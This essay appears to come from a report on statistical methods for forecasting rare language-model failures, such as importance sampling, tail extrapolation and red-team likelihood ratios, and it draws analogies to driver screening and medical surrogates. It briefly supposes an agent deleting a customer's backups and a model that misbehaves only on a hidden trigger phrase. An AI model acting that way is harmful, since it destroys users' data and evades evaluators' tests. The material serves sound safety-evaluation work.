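An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can sample those cases more heavily. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations are risky and the model fails in 1 of every 1,000 of those. A uniform sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 1,000 risky ones and one failure, while a sample of 100,000 risky conversations would contain about 100 failures.

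The second sample's failure rate, 1 in 1,000, applies only to risky conversations. Multiplying it by their share of use gives their contribution to the overall rate:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 per 100,000 conversations

The 95% interval for this contribution is about 0.8 to 1.2 per 100,000 with 100 failures, and about 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000 with the single failure in the uniform sample.

The estimate depends on the assumption that risky conversations make up 1% of use. If they make up 5%, they contribute 5 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the estimate is five times too low. Collecting more risky conversations only narrows the interval around the wrong number. The evaluator should use the same rule to measure the share and to draw the sample. If a classifier picks out the risky conversations, the right share is the fraction of all conversations it flags. Any risky conversations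 it misses belong to the ordinary group and still count toward the estimate.

The ordinary group needs its own sample. Suppose the evaluator takes 50,000 conversations from each group and finds 50 failures in the risky group and none in the ordinary one. The risky group still contributes about 1 failure per 100,000 conversations overall, but the ordinary group could contribute up to 6 per 100,000 and still plausibly show none in a sample this size. Most of the uncertainty about the product's failure rate now comes from the ordinary group. Oversampling risky conversations makes the estimate for that group more precise, but leaves less data for finding failures elsewhere.

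This is a simple case of importance sampling, which draws cases from a distribution Q that favours failures and then corrects for the difference from the distribution of real use, P:

estimated rate = (1/N) × sum over the failures found of P(x)/Q(x)

If a sample contains only risky conversations, P(x)/Q(x) is 0.01 for each one. Williams and colleagues suggest adding this kind of correction to OpenAI's replay method but have not published results from it.

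Kim and colleagues used observed failures to choose where to sample next. They took templates from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and filled each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. They counted a problem as a failure if the model's most common answer across several attempts was wrong. Failures clustered heavily around certain values. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. The method starts with a uniform sample, shifts towards the values that appear in failures, and repeats. For the same precision, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling in the best case, but only 3.7 times fewer in another.

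Q must give every input that can fail some chance of being chosen, or the estimate will be too low. Kim and colleagues therefore mix in some uniform sampling. If uniform draws make up 10% of the sample, no ratio P(x)/Q(x) can exceed 10, so one surprising failure can't dominate the estimate.

Their method is harder to apply to a chatbot. It samples uniformly until it finds a failure, and the researchers left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures. The error rates they report are mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, at least ten times the 0.001% that "five nines" implies. They also knew P exactly because they had made every version of a problem equally likely, but nobody has a list of all possible real conversations and their probabilities.

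### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a method for forecasting failures that have not yet appeared. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produced a safe reply may still have a small probability of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimate this probability for each test request, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest probability among many more requests.

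They convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

log(share of requests scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores. Among n requests, the highest score should be near the point that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n and solving gives:

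ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The paper prints log n − b in the first of these formulas, which appears to be a sign error.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that among 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability of harm is 1 in 10^6 and the highest is 1 in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the two. The method assumes that it will fall by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold, to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would have a probability of 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. But the forecast depends heavily on the top values. If the highest probability in the test had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast would be 0.3%.

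Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast results for as many as 90,000. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows both methods' average logarithmic errors, converted into factors.

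| Forecast | Extrapolation from the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any request | 50 times | 250 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | 20 times | 320 times |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |

The extrapolation is clearly better, but an average error of a factor of 50 is large. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The extrapolation underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred on the cautious side more often.

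In most of these tests, the "failure" was one particular sentence of harmful instructions, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead sampled at least 100 replies to each request and searched them for a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were much higher and had less room to vary. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any request would produce the keyword more than half the time.

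The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in deployment would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The test and deployment requests also came from the same source, which makes forecasting much easier than it would be for a real release.

### Measuring the risk of one request

The extrapolation requires a failure probability for each request, and sampling replies until a rare failure appears can take a very large number of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces that number with importance sampling. The method alters the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weights each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the altered model. If half of the altered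 model's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's failure probability is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

On 313 harmful requests, the estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. In the ordinary sampling, Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times each.

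Small changes in wording had large effects too. The researchers had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to break the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated probability of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest rewording. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other people word the same request differently.

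The smallest estimates remain unconfirmed, because ordinary sampling with 10,000 replies can't check a probability of 1 in 8 million and the comparison left out requests for which sampling found no failures. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models, whereas Jones and colleagues' approach can work from repeated replies alone.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n new requests has a failure probability above a threshold τ:

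chance = 1 − (share of requests at or below τ)^n

The forecasts were accurate, but the test was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. The researchers randomly divided 7,725 rewordings and used 30% to forecast results on the other 70%. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and both would have included rewordings of nearly every original request. This tests the method on new wordings, but hardly on new subjects.

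### Earlier work on rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token, with the reply to each input held fixed. Wu and Hilton ran about 4 billion inputs to find the true rates, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method then had to estimate these rates from about 65,000 runs.

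Importance sampling gave the best estimates of how often rare failures occur. A second method fit a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail, which doesn't require finding an input that causes the failure. Both methods beat ordinary sampling. However, the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the failure being estimated was the output of a single word, which a developer could filter out.

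In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to these small models and found that the best method depends on which errors matter most. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero, while Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method usually scored best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but Wu and Hilton's could score best when underestimates counted much more. Under the scoring rule that Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low is penalized almost five times as much as one ten times too high. An evaluator should decide how much each kind of error counts before comparing methods, because that decision can change which method scores best.

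*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the frequency of rare failures in stages. To estimate how often a model produces an extremely long reply, the researchers keep the prompts that produced the longest replies, generate variations that produce replies at least as long, and repeat. If 10% of prompts pass each of three stages and 20% of the last group reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needs access only to the model's replies, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, it builds prompts from randomly generated tokens, and the estimates changed substantially depending on how those tokens were generated. The researchers warn that their figures don't estimate how common the failure is in deployment. The figures could help a developer compare models, but forecasting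 failures in deployment requires a distribution of real requests.

### What adversarial tests can establish

In an adversarial test, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail. One confirmed success proves that the failure is possible, even if it never appeared in a million sampled conversations. It also shows how severe the failure can be. For example, a transcript in which an agent deletes a customer's backups lets engineers see what the agent could access, whether anything stopped it and whether the customer could recover the data.

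The success rate of such a search does not measure the failure rate in use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others if it covers the wrong area or stops too soon. For the same reason, 10,000 failed attacks don't give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate users will experience.

Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding failures can become a form of importance sampling if the evaluator can calculate each input's probability under both the search and ordinary use. Nobody can calculate either probability for a paragraph that an expert attacker wrote. It is more practical to identify what the successful attacks have in common, such as a request to clean up old files, and measure how often that situation occurs in the logs. The evaluator can then oversample it as described above.

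The ordinary failure rate is also the wrong measure when someone is trying to cause the failure. If a request for weapon instructions succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a person who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer, assuming the tries are independent and nobody blocks the account. For deliberate misuse, evaluators should report how much time, skill and repetition an attack takes, which adversarial testing measures more directly than the ordinary failure rate does.

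### Assumptions that break the estimates

The 3/n bound assumes independent trials, but conversations from one user often resemble one another. If each user contributes k conversations, and r is the correlation between failures in two of them, the sample is worth roughly:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose 50,000 users have 20 conversations each, none of the million conversations contains the failure, and the correlation r between one user's conversations is 0.5. The sample is then equivalent to about 95,000 independent conversations, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 per million to about 32. An evaluator can't estimate r for a failure that has never appeared, so a cautious alternative is to count users instead of conversations, which gives a bound of 3/50,000, or 60 per million. Running the same input many times creates a similar problem. The clustering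 that Kim and colleagues found suggests that an evaluator would learn little about the inputs a model handles badly from another 100 runs of an input it handles well.

Whether failures are independent also matters after release. An average of 100 failures per billion conversations could mean failures spread evenly over time, or none for months and then hundreds in a day after someone publishes a prompt that triggers the failure. With agents, one early mistake can affect every later step. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the chance of completing n independent tasks without failure, and excludes agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools.

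Extrapolation also assumes that the riskiest requests in deployment are more extreme versions of the riskiest ones in the test. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase would violate this assumption. If the test omits the phrase, every request in it could have a failure probability near zero, and the ten highest scores couldn't be used to predict the failure. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs wide enough that every possible deployment input has some small probability of appearing, but they didn't try this in their experiments.

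Like replay, these methods can't account for a feature that didn't exist when the evaluator drew the sample. Suppose the old uses of a product produce 100 failures in a billion conversations. The developer then adds a feature that appears in 0.1% of conversations and fails once in 10,000 uses. That adds 100 failures per billion conversations, doubling the total. Until people have used the feature, the evaluator can test it adversarially and calculate the total under several assumed rates of use and failure. The evaluator should label the results scenarios rather than estimates.

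## What driver vision tests and medical screening can teach

Licensing authorities also have to predict failures before they happen. They routinely use eyesight tests to help decide who may drive, and researchers have compared these tests with people's driving and crash records for decades. The lesson from medicine is harsher, because doctors who relied on one proxy prescribed drugs that killed patients.

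### Eyesight, attention and a driving test

In *Visual attention outperforms visual-perceptual parameters required by law*, Grundler and Strasburger (2020) examined whether the visual measures in German law predict how well older people drive. They measured the vision of 84 licensed drivers aged 60 to 91 and gave them about two hours of computer tests, including tests of attention and reaction time. Each person then drove a 20-kilometre route in real traffic. A driving instructor and a psychologist scored their behaviour at 52 points along the route and gave an overall mark. Twenty-five people drove badly enough that they might have failed a licensing test.

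Sharpness of vision (acuity) and the width of the visual field together explained about 17% of the variation in the marks. Two attention tests explained about 30%. One had people judge whether patterns matched, and the other had them track a moving target while watching for signals at the edge of their vision. All four measures together explained about 39%. The attention tests therefore had more incremental validity, adding roughly 21 percentage points to what the vision measures explained, compared with 8 points when vision was added to attention.

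Grundler and Strasburger conclude that the legally required measures had "no meaningful impact on driving performance", which goes further than their results. Acuity still had a statistically significant relationship with the marks after they accounted for attention (p = 0.023). The study also covered a restricted range of eyesight, because every participant met the legal standard for acuity and the researchers excluded three people with serious loss of visual field. An eyesight rule may work by keeping people with very poor sight off the road, in which case a study of licensed drivers can't measure its benefit. Nobody had screened the drivers for poor attention, so their attention scores could vary more. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

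The psychologist who marked the driving had also run the laboratory tests, so the test results could have influenced the marks. The instructor, who also marked the driving, had not seen the test results. The two sets of marks agreed closely (rank correlation 0.86), which makes a large bias less likely.

The researchers then combined the two visual measures and the two attention tests to classify each driver.

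| Classification | Poor drivers on the road | Good drivers on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit | 11 | 4 |
| Fit | 13 | 55 |

The paper reports a sensitivity of 46%, which is 11 out of 24 poor drivers, but this leaves out one of the 25, and 11 out of 25 is 44%. The specificity was 93%. The battery classified 80% of the drivers correctly, but calling every driver fit would have been correct for 70%. It also passed three of the seven worst drivers. These results may overstate the battery's accuracy, because the researchers fitted the classification rule to the same people they then classified.

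Other test batteries have caught a larger share of unsafe drivers. Grundler and Strasburger cite two studies by Wood and colleagues with sensitivities of 80% and 89% and specificities of 73% and 77%. Wood and colleagues included tests of movement and balance, and chose their cut-offs after looking at the results, slightly favouring sensitivity. The German study used a standard cut-off of 50% predicted probability. A lower one would have caught more poor drivers but also failed more good ones, so the choice of cut-off explains some of the difference between the studies.

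### Attention and crash records

A driving test is a proxy for crashes, and a driver who scores poorly won't necessarily crash. The best-known attention test in crash research is the useful field of view test. In the version that Rubin, Ng and colleagues (2007) used in *A Prospective, Population-Based Study of the Role of Visual Impairment*, a car or truck flashes in the centre of a screen. The person identifies it while locating a second vehicle near the edge, sometimes among distracting triangles. The current commercial version takes 10 to 15 minutes on an ordinary computer, according to *Transforming a Concept in a Tool* (Saccani, Contemori and colleagues, 2022).

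Rubin and colleagues cite an early study in which drivers with a 40% reduction in their useful field of view were six times as likely to have crashed in the previous five years. Because that study used past crashes, it didn't test predictive validity. Owsley, Ball and colleagues did test it in *Visual processing impairment and risk of motor vehicle crash among older adults*. They followed drivers for the next three years and found that the same reduction was associated with 2.2 times the crash risk.

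In another prospective study, Rubin and colleagues examined 1,801 Maryland drivers aged 65 to 84 and followed them in state crash records for about three years. In that time, 120 of them crashed. The researchers gave the attention test to a random half of the participants, and a loss of 40 points on its 90-point scale was associated with 2.12 times the crash risk (95% interval 1.32 to 3.39). Acuity did not predict crashes, but people with poor acuity were about twice as likely not to drive at all, so the range of acuity among drivers was restricted here too.

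A proxy can be a strong predictor across a population and still be a poor basis for judging one person. About 41% of the drivers had lost at least 40 points. Suppose that this group had 2.12 times the crash risk of everyone else, and that 6.7% of all drivers crashed, as in the full study. Then 9.7% of this group and 4.6% of the other drivers would have crashed. If an authority took away the group's licences, only about one in ten of the people who lost them would have crashed, and 40% of the crashes would still happen. This calculation is rough because the published ratio compares drivers 40 points apart rather than these two groups.

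The relationship between a proxy and failures can also change direction. Among drivers who were not very sensitive to glare, slightly greater sensitivity went with fewer crashes, but among more sensitive drivers it went with more. The researchers suspected that people with mild problems drove more cautiously, but the pattern remained after they adjusted for changes in driving habits. An evaluator who fitted a single straight line to such data could wrongly conclude that the measure predicts nothing.

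Other studies had mixed results. *Can High-risk Older Drivers be Identified in a DMV Setting* (Ball, Roenker and colleagues, 2003) found that one part of the useful-field test had the strongest association with at-fault crashes of the measures tested, with a rate ratio of 3.78. Swain, McGwin and colleagues used video to confirm crashes and near-crashes among 154 drivers with age-related eye conditions. Processing speed, motion perception and contrast sensitivity were moderately associated with these events, although contrast sensitivity had not predicted crashes in Maryland. A visual measure may be more useful in a group whose eyesight varies more.

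*Does Useful Field of Vision Predict Attention While Driving* (Dunterman and Intrieri, 2021) found that the useful-field test did not predict driving-simulator performance in 48 older adults or in 48 students. Samples of this size could easily miss a modest relationship. *Different deployments of attentional breadth selectively predict UFOV task performance* cites three meta-analyses that found a consistent relationship between the test and driving performance. The evidence therefore favours a real but moderate relationship. Among licensed drivers, there is better evidence that the useful-field test predicts crashes than that acuity does.

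### How prevalence changes a verdict

A test's value also depends on who takes it. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1,000 drivers take it.

| Result | 5% of drivers are unsafe | 50% of drivers are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe drivers who fail | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| Safe drivers who fail | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
| Failing results that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
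| Passing results that are right | 855 of 860 (99.4%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |

The test is equally accurate in both columns, but a failing result is correct 32% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. In a sample where about 30% of people were poor drivers, 73% of the German battery's failing results were correct. If 5% were poor drivers, only 26% of failing results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

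The calculation applies to releases too. If 5% of the models a developer considers have a serious hidden fault, a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity will raise about two false alarms for every correct one. About 99.4% of the models that pass will be sound, but this is less impressive than it looks because 95% of all the models were sound before testing.

Medical screening usually deals with false alarms by following a cheap first test with a more accurate one. Suppose the 140 drivers who failed take a second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. About 50 fail again, and 81% of those who do are unsafe. However, the two tests together miss about 10 of the 50 unsafe drivers, up from 5 with the first test alone. In AI evaluation, the independence assumption is easy to violate. If the same language model grades both tests, it may repeat its mistakes, and the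 second result then adds little information.

Even an accurate screening test can do harm, depending on what people do after failing it. Grundler and Strasburger cite a cognitive screening programme for older drivers that was followed by a rise in fatal accidents, possibly because people who stopped driving began walking, which was more dangerous for them. Similarly, if a developer rejects a new model, users will be left with an alternative, such as the old model, which may be worse.

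### When improving the proxy makes the outcome worse

In the 1980s, doctors often gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. Survivors with many of these beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. To test this, investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

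*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had reduced irregular beats, the surrogate endpoint, but more than doubled the death rate. Irregular beats were a real sign of risk, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways.

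Shortly before this, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had defined what a surrogate must do. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually turn this definition into four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
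4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the true outcome.

The fourth is the most demanding. In symbols:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The CAST drugs violated it, because patients whose irregular beats the drugs had controlled were more likely to die if they kept taking them.

For an AI system, the treatment is a change to the model, the surrogate is its test score, and the outcome is its failure rate in use. A correlation between scores and failures across past models bears only on the third criterion. Suppose two versions each fail on 2% of a benchmark's prompts, but one reached that rate through broad safety training and the other by practising on very similar prompts. If the first fails 10 times per 100,000 conversations in use and the second 30 times, the score violates the fourth criterion, because an evaluator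 can't use it to tell the two versions apart. User approval may have failed in this way for GPT-4o, because OpenAI had added approval ratings to the model's training signals.

Training on a proxy is sometimes reasonable. Saccani and colleagues cite evidence that some attention training reduces road accidents among older people. If so, the training presumably improves a skill people use when driving. A developer who trains on a benchmark should keep a second measure of the same failure out of training and check that both improve.

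The fourth criterion is also hard to establish, because a study may find no further effect of the treatment only because it is too small to detect one. Statisticians therefore developed methods that compare many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. An AI developer could similarly compare the change in a benchmark score from one release to the next with the change in the failure rate. Six releases give only five such changes, so the developer would need several years of releases, or data from other companies, to learn much.

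### What a clean red-team result can prove

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the idea of a surrogate to AI safety tests. A proxy supports a claim about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population of interest. Kaur requires a safety test to have enough cases, cases that represent real use, and results that carry over to requests outside the test.

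Most of the paper is about the first condition. It asks how far a test with no failures should change someone's belief that a model is risky. The answer is a likelihood ratio, which compares the chance of a clean result from a risky model with the chance of one from an acceptable model:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − risky rate) / (1 − acceptable rate))^n

Multiplying the odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the risky one. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts, a risky rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, the ratio is about 0.07, so a clean result cuts the odds of risk by a factor of 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3. The next table gives the number of clean prompts needed for three strengths of evidence.

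| Fall in the odds of risk | Risky rate 1% | Risky rate 0.1% | Risky rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so these suites can provide strong evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

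How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as costly as delaying a safe one, a clean result justifies release only if:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds of risk)

With L = 100 and even prior odds, the odds of risk have to fall by a factor of 100.

Kaur's claim that, for common failures, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure is one of the paper's main claims, but it is less striking than it sounds. Suppose again that the rates are 1% and 0.5% and the test has 520 prompts. The risky model would fail about five times on average and the acceptable one between two and three times, so a single failure is also evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur notes this reversal in the paper but not in the abstract. With 520 prompts, a single failure is evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than a clean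 result is of acceptability, only when the risky rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

The most useful part of the paper extends the method to red teaming, where experts adapt their attacks as they go. If a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the driver test in the table above. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is risky by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds as much, if risky models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. By the same calculation, passing the German driving battery cuts the odds that someone is a poor driver by a factor of 1.7.

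An evaluator therefore learns little about the value of a clean result from a high attack success rate. To find out, the evaluator should run the same campaign on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and estimate how often the campaign succeeds against an acceptable model. Kaur warns against counting each message as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one campaign and has to start over to get a second observation.

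Published failure rates can also depend on whether they count prompts or replies. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful replies to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful replies, the rate per reply was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

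On the second condition, Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. A model with no failures on the benchmark could still fail at any rate in use, unless some assumption links benchmark prompts to real messages. But the real messages came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

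Kaur assumes the failure rates, and the paper doesn't compare any test score with later failures. Its calculations can show that a test with no failures is too small to support a claim, but showing that a benchmark is a good surrogate still requires outcome data.

### Cameras, predictions and self-driving cars

Researchers can compare a quick test of a self-driving system with its actual driving, much as the driver studies did for people. In the quick test, called offline evaluation, they show the system recorded scenes and measure how closely its steering or planned path matches an expert driver's. In online evaluation, the system drives, usually in a simulator.

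*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared models' offline prediction error with how well they drove. Models with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing better test data and a better error measure strengthened the relationship between the two.

The mismatch arises partly because a recording keeps the car on the expert's path whatever the system does. If the system steers slightly too far left in one frame, the next frame still shows the car in the middle of the lane. On the road, that error would move the car, and the system would have to recover from a position that isn't in the recording. Testing a chatbot on one reply in a recorded conversation has the same limitation, because the user never reacts to the new reply.

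Offline tests can also give good scores to a system that has no view of the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a simple model that received the car's past path and speed but no camera images. On a standard offline measure of path error, it did about as well as systems that used camera images. Cars mostly continue as they were going, so a system can get a good average score without detecting pedestrians. An evaluator can run the same check on any benchmark by removing information the task should require. If the score hardly changes, the benchmark isn't measuring the use of that information.

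A standard detection score for camera perception can penalise a system as much for missing a distant parked car as for missing a child in front of it, a limitation similar to that of an eye chart. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed scoring each perception error by how much it changes the car's planned path.

Newer offline tests better predict how well a system drives in simulation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added artificial views to real recordings, showing what the car would see if it had drifted, turned or changed speed. The test gave more weight to the views closest to where the system would probably have driven. Its scores explained about 80% of the variation in full simulation results, compared with 70% for the best existing offline method.

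This is good evidence that an offline proxy improves when it includes the consequences of a system's own errors. But the outcome in that study came from another simulation, so the result doesn't show how well either test predicts crashes on real roads.

### Where the comparison with people fails

The driver studies included many separate people, an advantage that AI evaluators lack. Rubin and colleagues could relate test scores to crashes in 1,801 drivers, and they still considered having only 120 crashes a limitation. A developer may have six past models, several of them derived from the same earlier model.

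People's abilities also change fairly slowly. In the Maryland study, an attention test given at the start still predicted crashes over the following three years. A language model with fixed weights doesn't age, but developers update their models often, and changing a model's instructions or tools can alter its behaviour without any new training. A validation study of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the product people use a few months later.

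Another difference is that chatbots have no outcome records comparable to those for driving. Maryland already held crash records linked to driving licences, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's memories. Such records can be incomplete, which is why Swain and colleagues used video.

A driver can memorise an eye chart, but licensing authorities rarely have to worry that most applicants have. A model may have been trained on a public benchmark thousands of times without its developer knowing.

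Models also fail in combinations of circumstances that would not trouble a person with the same test score. Someone who can read an eye chart can usually read a road sign in another town. But the ranking of language models can reverse when they are run in different software, and medical models that scored almost equally on clean cases differed more when patients' accounts contained contradictions. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about untested settings for a model than for a person.

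The last difference is scale. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1% chance of crashing. About 10 will crash, and almost certainly no more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 people use one model with a 1% chance of a hidden fault that harms everyone who uses it. The expected number of people harmed is still 10, but there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. A licensing authority can accept a test that misses some unsafe drivers, because each of them drives one car. A developer who misses a fault in a model may deploy the model to millions of users at once. However, a single repair or rollback can also remove the fault everywhere, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did.

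### What carries over

This contrast may make people look too consistent, because drivers also vary with context. In the Maryland study, 13% of participants stopped driving at night and 33% stopped driving in unfamiliar places. Grundler and Strasburger note that contrast sensitivity predicted crashes among people with cataracts but not in some studies of the general population. Researchers who validate a driving test in one group can't assume that it works in another, and AI evaluators face the same problem when they change the context of use.

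The reply is right about the statistics. Sensitivity, predictive value and likelihood ratios apply to programs as well as people, as long as failure is clearly defined and the test cases represent the intended use. People who evaluate AI also have some advantages over driving researchers. They can give an unchanged model the same task thousands of times, change one detail at a time, and let it fail in a simulation without injuring anyone.

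But the reply doesn't supply the missing data. An evaluator can estimate how often one version of a chatbot fails by sampling from millions of conversations, much as a driving researcher samples from thousands of drivers. Testing whether a benchmark predicts which versions will fail requires comparing versions, and the evaluator may have only six. No formula from medicine or road safety can make extra conversations substitute for extra versions.

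## Making the release decision and rechecking the proxy

The decision to release a model depends on how wrong the forecast failure rate may be, how many people will use the model, how badly a failure could hurt them, and what they would use instead, as well as on the forecast itself.

### From a rate to a number of failures

Suppose an evaluator forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 conversations for a product with 50 million conversations a week:

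expected failures = (10 / 100,000) × 50,000,000 = 5,000 a week

If the forecast may be wrong by a factor of two, the range is 2,500 to 10,000 failures a week. A pass mark of 15 per 100,000 allows 7,500 failures a week, which is above the central estimate of 5,000 but below the upper estimate.

Suppose the range contains the true rate 80% of the time, and the forecast is as likely to be half the true rate as double it. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true rate has about a 23% chance of exceeding 15. A developer who looks only at the central estimate would exceed their own limit in almost a quarter of such releases. To reduce that chance to 10%, they would need a forecast of 7.5 or less, so that twice the forecast stays within the limit.

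The error factor should come from past forecasts of the same failure. If the next release resembles the earlier ones, its forecast error has a one in five chance of exceeding the largest of four past errors, so four good forecasts don't rule out a bad one. OpenAI reports that the largest errors of its replay method were roughly ten times its median error, and warns that even occasional large errors make it hard to tell a real rise from a fault in the simulation.

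Severity needs its own calculation. The next table divides the 5,000 failures into the classes used earlier for medical advice, with invented shares.

| Worst likely result of following the reply | Share of failures | Central estimate per week | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting harm | 90% | 4,500 | 2,250 to 9,000 |
| Harm that needs treatment | 9.8% | 490 | 245 to 980 |
| Death or permanent injury | 0.2% | 10 | 5 to 20 |

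Actual injuries would be fewer, because some users ignore the advice. Each class of failure needs its own limit. Under a single limit on all failures, the most serious class could double from 10 to 20 a week without affecting the decision, as long as the mildest class fell by 10. The most serious class is also the hardest to forecast, since a sample with 50 failures would usually contain none from that class.

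A developer needs a limit on the failure rate as well as on the total number of failures. A product with 500,000 conversations a week would have only 50 failures a week at the same rate, but each conversation would be just as risky.

The developer should also compare the new model with the one it would replace. If the old model fails 12 times per 100,000 conversations, it causes 6,000 failures a week. On the central estimate of the new model's failure rate, each week of delay leads to 1,000 more failures than releasing it would. But if the new model's true rate is 20 per 100,000, releasing it adds 4,000 failures a week.

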